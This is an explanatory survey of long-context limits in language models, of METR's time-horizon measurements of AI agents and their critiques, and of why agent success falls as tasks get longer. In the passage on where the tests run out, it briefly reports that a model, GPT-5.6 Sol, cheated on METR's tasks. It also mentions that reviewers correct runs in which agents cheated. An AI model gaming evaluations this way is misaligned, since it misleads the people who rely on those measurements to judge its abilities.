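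A model whose context window has been extended may also look better than it is. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that with the wrong settings, a model can still predict the next word of a long text well but be unable to retrieve information from it. Most words depend mainly on the last few sentences, so average prediction quality is a poor measure of how well the model uses distant facts.

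Wu and colleagues argue that a head needs the fast pairs to distinguish neighbours, but that these pairs also make scores fluctuate with distance. A query about a country might score "France" higher at one distance and "chair" higher at another. They tested this by strengthening, weakening or freezing the fast pairs in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, without retraining. Accuracy rose in nearly two thirds of 49 task settings, by as much as 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. These gains are inflated because they picked the best of several adjustments for each setting using the same examples they scored. Still, changing only how the models handled position had a substantial effect on accuracy.

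### What training leaves out

Long distances between tokens are rare even within the length a model has trained on. In a text of 8,192 tokens, 8,191 pairs are one position apart, but only 192 are 8,000 positions apart. Du and colleagues relate their results to earlier work by researchers who blame an uneven distribution of positions in training.

Text in which distant passages depend on each other is rarer still. In a novel, a model can predict thousands of sentences from the same page, and only a few, like those in the ferry scene, depend on something 60,000 tokens earlier. A long training example made by joining unrelated articles has no such sentences. Next-word prediction therefore trains a model only weakly to use distant information.

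This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence for dilution. Gollapudi and colleagues compared their small model with MSA-4B, which had been trained on far longer contexts. On the web queries, the two models scored about the same up to 2,500 documents. With 10,000 documents, MSA-4B got 16.0% right and the small model got 0.2%. MSA-4B is also about seven times larger, but if size were the reason, it should have done better with fewer documents too.

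Developers have started to train on much longer examples. DeepSeek adapted its reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, to handle sequences of a million tokens. DeepSeek's V4 model also differs from its predecessor in architecture and training data, so we can't tell from its scores how much training on longer sequences helped.

### Why the beginning and end do better

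The tests in *Lost in the Middle* moved the same document to different positions, so the dip in accuracy came from position itself. *Jet-Long* describes a matching U shape in attention, with too little weight on the middle. The reasons for this shape are less certain.

Models' better use of information at the end of the context probably comes partly from training, since recent words are usually the best guide to the next one. RoPE may also contribute. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* shows that, with RoPE, an attention head's tendency to attend more to similar tokens than to random ones weakens with distance.

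One likely factor at the beginning of the context is that every later token can attend to the first few tokens. Another is the attention sink. Softmax forces each head to distribute all of its weight, and when a head has nothing useful to attend to, it often puts much of that weight on the first tokens. If a sink takes half the weight, the rest of the context shares the other half. V4 adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, so a head can give almost no weight to any token.

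Instructions get a smaller share of a model's attention as the context grows, even when they come first. *LaPA²* (2025) measured attention to a fixed opening passage while a model wrote a long text, and found that it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the total length. If all tokens had equal weight, 1,000 tokens of instructions would get 10% of the attention at 10,000 tokens and 1% at 100,000. A model writing a novel from a one-page brief would give the brief less and less weight as the novel got longer, unless some attention heads learned to keep attending to it.

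### The cost of attention, and cheaper kinds

The model compares each token with every token before it, which makes about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens. A text ten times as long therefore takes about a hundred times as much attention computation. The model also stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. This cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

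In a common design that DeepSeek uses as a baseline, each layer caches 4,096 bytes per token. A model with 60 layers would need about 246 gigabytes for a million tokens. At that length, the cache takes up more memory than the weights of most models, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

Processing a long context takes a lot of computation. This doesn't directly make answers worse, but it makes training on long examples expensive. It has also led developers to replace full attention with versions that use less computation by skipping parts of the context or representing them less precisely.

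DeepSeek V4 uses two such versions in alternating layers. One merges the keys and values of every few tokens into a single entry, quickly scores all the entries, and attends only to the highest-scoring ones, which is a form of sparse attention. The other merges much larger groups of tokens but attends to all of the merged entries. Both also keep the most recent tokens unmerged. The savings have drawbacks, since merging can blur an exact figure or name, and a layer can't use an entry that its scoring step didn't select.

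*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek V3.2 and a cache 10% of the size. That cache is about 2% of the size of the common design's, or roughly 5 gigabytes in the example above. Retrieval on MRCR stayed stable up to 128,000 tokens, then declined. On CorpusQA, a million-token test closer to real use, V4 scored 62.0%, compared with 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 53.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

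Skipping text doesn't have to reduce accuracy, as long as the selection step keeps the right passages. When Gollapudi and colleagues discarded most of the documents, accuracy rose because the discarded ones no longer diluted the model's attention.

Linear attention saves more by replacing the growing cache with a fixed amount of memory that it updates with each new token. This keeps the work per token constant, but new information has to share the memory with everything before it, so details can get lost.

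Developers therefore usually combine linear layers with other kinds of layers. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes two patterns in recent large models. Some models add a few full-attention layers, which can look up any earlier token but need a cache that grows with the context. Others add layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. This keeps memory constant, but information about older tokens remains only in the linear layers' compressed state.

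These hybrids have so far done poorly on exhaustive tasks. In Willette and colleagues' test of record-by-record processing, the hybrid Nemotron 3 Super fell from 71.1% at 4,000 tokens to 13.8% at 128,000. Kimi Linear, another hybrid, was among the models with no error-free documents at 128,000 tokens, well behind DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller V4 model. But V4 Flash has about six times as many weights as Kimi Linear and was trained differently, so the architecture may not explain the gap.

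### Are any of these limits in principle?

If its scores are bounded, softmax attention must eventually lose the ability to focus on a single token as the context grows. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) shows that if all scores stay between −B and B, no token's weight can exceed e^(2B)/n, where n is the number of tokens in the context. How soon this matters depends on B. If scores can range from −10 to 10, the limit has no effect until the context reaches about 485 million tokens. At a million tokens, a head with that range could still put over 99% of its weight on a single token.

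The limit is also specific to softmax attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies a replacement for softmax that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If k relevant tokens score clearly higher than the rest, each keeps a weight of about 1/k no matter how much text surrounds them.

Wu and colleagues also derive a length limit for RoPE. Under certain conditions, a head can't both keep a stable preference between two given tokens and tell neighbouring positions apart beyond that length. This limit applies to one comparison in one head, and a model has many heads that could divide the two jobs. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect retrieval at close to a million tokens suggests that none of these limits prevents simple lookups at that length.

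Models that use only linear attention face the firmest limit, because their fixed amount of memory can't hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text, however well they are trained. A hybrid with a few full-attention layers avoids this limit, but its cache still grows with every token it reads.

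## How long a task can AI complete, measured in human working time?

In early 2026, the best agent with a published measurement succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. A year earlier, the figure was about one hour. Later models are too capable for these tests to measure reliably, so their limit on such tasks is uncertain. Their limit is even less certain on tasks where no program can check the result.

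### From test runs to a time horizon

The numbers come from METR, which introduced its method in the March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An easy task might be to look up a fact, and a harder one might be to train a program that sorts items into categories. Each task is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a program can check.

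To measure how long the tasks take people, METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task, because two is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. A fourth engineer who gives up after six hours has no effect on the result.

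METR then chooses a harness for each model using a small set of practice tasks, and launches six independent runs of every task in the larger test set. Each run has token and time limits. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct those runs' scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate p from the human time t:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

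The fraction on the left is the odds of success, so an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. The number α sets how high the curve lies, and β sets how fast the odds fall each time task length doubles.

Suppose an agent tries three tasks six times each. It succeeds five times at a half-hour task, three times at a two-hour task and once at an eight-hour task. Its odds of success are 5 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 5, so they fall by a factor of five whenever the task gets four times as long. With t in hours, the curve with α and β both equal to 0.805 passes through all three points. It crosses 50% at two hours and 80% at about 36 minutes, which are the agent's 50% and 80% horizons. The agent never attempted a 36-minute task, so its 80% horizon comes entirely from the curve.

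With hundreds of tasks, no curve of this shape can pass through every point, so the fitted curve only approximates the data. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. It gets a confidence interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs many times and repeating the calculation each time.

Both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January. Suppose the agent in the example succeeds three times instead of once at the eight-hour task and does as well as before on the other two. The best-fitting curve is now flatter. The 50% horizon rises from two hours to about five, but the 80% horizon falls from 36 minutes to 22, even though the agent didn't get worse at any task.

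### What a time horizon means

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete, partly because they can write code in one go and have fewer things to look up, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in a few hours. An agent that runs for ten days doesn't necessarily have a ten-day horizon.

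Human time also mixes several kinds of difficulty. One task may take a person eight hours because it has many dependent steps, and another because the person must first spend six hours learning an unfamiliar library. A model that learned the library in training can skip those six hours. A longer horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can do harder work, but weaker evidence that it can stay coherent through more steps.

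A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's example is OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it first put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run at about a third of the tasks, failed in every run at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps with the mixed tasks, but a user who doesn't know which group a task belongs to can't tell whether another attempt is worth paying for.

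METR bases task lengths on how long the work would take a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knows a project would usually be faster. Real jobs depend heavily on that knowledge, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do an experienced employee's day of work.

Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI takes over. Estimating how much faster a person works with an agent also requires knowing how long that person spends writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. METR notes that this would require much richer data, such as screen recordings.

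Users often need more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6.

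| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
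| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 16 hours or more | beyond the reliable range |

The January figures for recent models are probably a little high. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

The speed of the trend depends on the starting year. From 2019 on, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, close to the seven months in the original paper, which means it grew by a factor of about 3.6 per year. For models since 2023, the doubling time on the new tasks is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, or a factor of about 7 per year. Since 2024 it has been 89 days, or a factor of about 17 per year.

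Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old collection, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new collection lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes growth between them look faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The testing software also affects the measured time horizon. When METR ran the old tasks on its new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of the change is noise, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

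The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and estimated how hard each task was for AI, separately from how long it took people. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly rose at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As a result, the chart makes AI's improvement between 2 and 30 minutes look larger than it was. This affects older models most, since the best ones passed 30 minutes before 2026.

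### Where the tests run out

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted on January 14, 2026 that the longest measured horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, while the long-run trend implied a little under 20. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. But Cotra warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the tests had become nearly too easy.

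To estimate an upper limit on an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval, 66 hours, is therefore more than twice the length of any task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) suggested that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

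A month later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, has no usable estimate because it cheated, and its time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on the scoring.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of expert work, and more if some attempts failed. For long tasks, it has mostly relied on estimates of how long people would take. Time Horizon 1.1 had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

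Extrapolation can fill the gap only roughly. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days after Opus 4.6, it would have reached 55 to 60 hours by early December 2026. But the same calculation gives about 25 hours from the low end of Opus 4.6's interval and over 300 hours from the high end. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the writer Benjamin Todd estimated 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models by inferring horizons from Anthropic's internal index of model capability. Todd's estimate assumes that the relationship between the index and the horizon holds beyond the range where METR could check it.

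### Are the human times right?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the results rest on a very small and biased sample of people. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This addresses doubts about their competence but doesn't make them typical. Selecting strong people should make the human times too short, while giving them unfamiliar work makes the times longer than an experienced employee's. Nobody knows how nearly these two biases cancel out.

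Even with better sampling, four attempts per task don't give a very precise time. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much these weaknesses matter. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. People who fail would often have needed longer than those who succeed, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

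The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon becomes 2.3 hours and Opus 4.6's becomes nearly 28 hours, but Opus 4.6's is still 12 times as long.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. If METR did this, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than the recorded times suggest. METR's estimates of recent models' time horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR estimated.

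### Other curves that fit

Another dispute concerns the curve METR fits to each model's results. In March 2026, METR tried several reasonable alternatives and found that they lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The 50% horizon changes less with the choice of curve, but a reader who wants to know what an agent can do fairly reliably needs the 80% horizon. Naam gives that as 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

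Nguyen and Fithian's alternative to METR's approach replaces the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all AI models. It predicted held-out results better. They didn't challenge the exponential growth in time horizons, and the fit for each model doesn't use its release date.

Forecasts also depend on the shape of the trend over time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* treats the tasks like exam questions, which differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. With that approach, four different trends fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

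METR replies that it has considered other trends. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped logistic curve because it sees no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can change the predicted ceiling greatly.

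This reply supports the exponential as a description of the past. It doesn't rule out a future slowdown, and the comparison with other curves does not cover the rapid gains of late 2025 and 2026. On this evidence, it is reasonable to extrapolate over one doubling, but a forecast over six or seven doublings depends mostly on which curve the forecaster picked.

### Work that a program can't score

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. A program has to score the results, so the tasks leave little room for judgment. They also involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with. For example, no colleague changes the price function from dollars to cents while the agent is halfway through the files that rely on it. Few of the tasks involve a limited resource or severe consequences for a mistake.

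Witkin concludes that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR makes a narrower claim for the chart. The original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with horizons of different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

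AI could therefore have a 12-hour horizon on software tasks and a horizon of minutes on some other kind of work. Naam argues that mechanical scoring selects for clear-cut tasks even within computer science. Company data also support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

METR has since begun to test messier work directly. On November 20, 2026, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assesses public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research and development. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure."

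METR's updated task collection includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. This is the best evidence that the trend on checkable tasks continued beyond the range of the old tests. However, METR estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks, so the doubts about human times also apply to any horizon in that range.

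Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, they had to design new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers scored. A good test has to measure something worth knowing and be hard to pass by accident, and no program can check that. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, which is hard to reconcile with none of the tests being useful. Whichever account is right, the models have improved, because METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

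Two ratings a year apart don't give a doubling time, because the size of the gap between "borderline" and "clearly below" is unknown. On checkable tasks, METR can compare models on a scale of hours. A judge's standards may also shift as the work gets better. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain hard to establish.

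## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, even a tiny error rate per step becomes a serious problem after a few hundred steps. But this explains only part of the decline. Agents fail some tasks on every attempt, and they often build on their own mistakes without noticing.

### How small error rates add up

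Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. To find the number of steps at which its success rate has fallen to s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The table shows how many steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to 50%, 80% or 99%.

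| Per-step reliability | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

When errors are rare, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests of single steps can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 50% length from 69 steps to 138, though the gain seems negligible on a single-step test. The length of task AI can complete could thus keep doubling while the gains per step shrink.

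Sholto Douglas relied on this arithmetic in 2024 when he said that agents lacked "nines of reliability". A year earlier, the AI researcher Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions to argue that models which write one token after another are doomed. Both views are compatible with the formula, but they differ on whether p can keep rising and whether agents can repair their mistakes.

### A half-life for agents

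It is hard to say how many steps a real job has, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. Ord's model assumes a constant hazard rate. For every minute of work a human would need, an agent that hasn't failed yet has the same small chance of failing. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of an isotope with half-life h:

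$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here t is the length of the task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best AI system was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them, 0.25, matched the predicted 0.32 within the margin of error.

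Later models fit much worse. According to METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, or 0.09 times its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours. If it fit, its 80% horizon would be almost four hours, but METR's figure is about 70 minutes.

Some of this gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested this by counting Opus 4.6 as successful on every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which brings the ratio back to roughly a quarter. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, and METR estimates that one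 person's time on a task can easily be off by a factor of two or three. The low ratio is therefore weaker evidence against a constant hazard than it seems.

### Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty

METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks near its horizon, and on about two thirds of them the model either always succeeded or always failed. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs of the same task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. Independent random slips can't produce so much agreement, so the outcome depended mostly on whether GPT-5 was able to do the task.

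Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. They would have expected about 60% if the result depended only on the model, how long the task takes humans, and chance.

Mixing easy and hard tasks also lowers the ratio between the two horizons. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 100 hours on the easy half of a test and one hour on the hard half. Its 50% horizon on the whole test would be 4.9 hours, but its 80% horizon would be only 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. Success on the easy tasks keeps the 50% horizon long, but to reach 80% the agent also needs a good chance of completing the hard tasks, which it has only when they are short.

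The size of this effect is uncertain. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimated the 80% horizon of the strongest model in its data at about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes for tasks picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar analysis had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that the paper had mistaken errors in estimated human times for differences in difficulty.

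A single hard step can make a long task fail for reasons that have little to do with length. An agent that does 499 steps perfectly and has a 50% chance at the other one will succeed half the time, but fitting p^H to that result would wrongly give every step a reliability of 99.86%. Longer tasks probably contain more hard steps, which is another reason success falls with length.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

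People's success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. Ord noted that in METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded at less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but warned that combining results from people of different abilities could produce the same curve.

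Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall as a task goes on. A shape parameter below 1 means the hazard falls. The parameter was below 1 for every model, at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and was about 0.37 for humans. Taken literally, this means an agent that gets through the beginning of a task is less likely to fail later in it. Because of this result, Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

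That was probably premature. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't show whether the hazard falls within a task. In the example with two kinds of task, each task has a constant hazard, but the combined curve looks as if the hazard were falling, because the agent's successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the kind that suits it. Any curve of METR's type could arise this way if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The same curve could even come from tasks with rising hazards.

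Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, the share of one-hour tasks on which two runs both succeed should equal the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks of the same kind, because both require two hours of work without a failure. A falling hazard would make the two-run share lower than the two-hour success rate, and a rising hazard would make it higher.

Zhao found no evidence of falling hazards in METR's runs. In METR's older data, the comparison pointed to rising hazards for the five strongest models. But in the newer data, this result disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Even where the result holds, it may only mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

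This uncertainty makes it nearly impossible to predict the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability. For Opus 4.6, assuming a constant hazard gives about ten minutes, while extending METR's fitted curve gives about 20 seconds. Ord reports that a Weibull curve typically gives a twentieth of the METR curve's estimate. These estimates are all unreliable because they depend on the shape of the curve where there is little data.

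### Experiments that vary the number of steps

Researchers can avoid the problems with human time by building tasks from a known number of steps. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task with 2 to 32 steps. The agent had to keep several account balances up to date, track a variable through a series of assignments, make a sequence of edits to a short string, or follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each link. A program checked the answers. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the shape of the decline is more informative than the scores.

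Mittal compared a p^H curve with two other shapes for each combination of model and task. The p^H curve fit best in 28 of 36 cases. In the other eight, success stayed close to perfect up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. These success rates for four of the models on the link-following task show how abrupt the decline could be.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
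| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Under p^H, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with four links, so it should have done nearly as well with eight, but it succeeded only a fifth of the time. The percentages seem to be based on about 15 runs each, so they are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

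The study also tried to separate the number of steps from the length of the context. On the three tasks without tools, Mittal compared three ways of delivering the same operations:

- one operation per turn, with the full history in the context
- one operation per turn, with a shortened history and a record of the current state
- all the operations in a single message

With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. With a single message, each doubling cut them by about 33%, which is not significantly different, though success was lower from the start. With the shortened history, each doubling cut the odds by half.

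Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline and context length doesn't. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Shortening the history may have removed information the agent needed, which could hide any benefit of a shorter context. The tasks also had at most 32 short operations, so the contexts were far too short to test what happens at hundreds of thousands of tokens, where length does seem to matter.

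On the longer tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, so a fixed p didn't describe what happened within a run either. The first mistake typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Part of the drop in accuracy may just be that mistake carrying forward, since a wrong account balance makes later balances wrong too.

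### Models that learn from their own mistakes, in the wrong direction

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that avoids this problem. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong.

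Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best in the main test, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without reasoning first. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with made-up ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, small models still did worse than at the start, presumably because of the longer context, while models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained nearly perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the share of wrong answers in the history increased.

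The researchers call this self-conditioning. They say it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, so it makes sense that size alone didn't help.

Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Either the training or this removal could explain the steady accuracy. For models without this training, asking them to check their own answers didn't fully stop earlier mistakes from lowering their accuracy, but removing old turns from their context helped.

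Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not do more than six with 80% accuracy. With it, GPT-5 did 2,176 at the same accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the p^H formula holds, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 additions and Claude about one in 1,900. Both would score above 99.9% on a test of single additions, but GPT-5 could do five times as many in one turn.

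Reasoning is now standard in the leading models, so self-conditioning in this form probably affects them much less. The researchers also observed it in more realistic agent tests, including web shopping. Still, a running total is much simpler to keep correct than a codebase, where an agent can't ignore its earlier work because its next change has to fit the code it has already written.

### What error correction changes

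The simplest model treats every mistake as final, but an agent can run tests, reread its work or compare two results. If checks catch and repair a share c of its mistakes before they do any harm, its effective reliability per step is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = 1 - (1-p)(1-c)$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and corrects a fraction c = 0.9 of its mistakes, only one mistake in ten remains, so its effective reliability is 0.999 per step. Its success rate then falls to 50% after 693 steps instead of 69. On a 500-step task, its chance of success rises from 0.7% to 61%, even though it makes mistakes as often as before. Better checks can therefore increase the length of tasks an agent completes as much as a better model can. Checking and repairing take extra steps, which reduces the gain somewhat.

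An unnoticed mistake does the most damage because later work depends on it. Suppose an agent changes a function to return prices in cents instead of dollars, but writes in its notes that the function still returns dollars. If a test fails immediately, the agent corrects one line, but if the mistake surfaces after the agent has edited a hundred files, it has to find and redo every edit that relied on the note.

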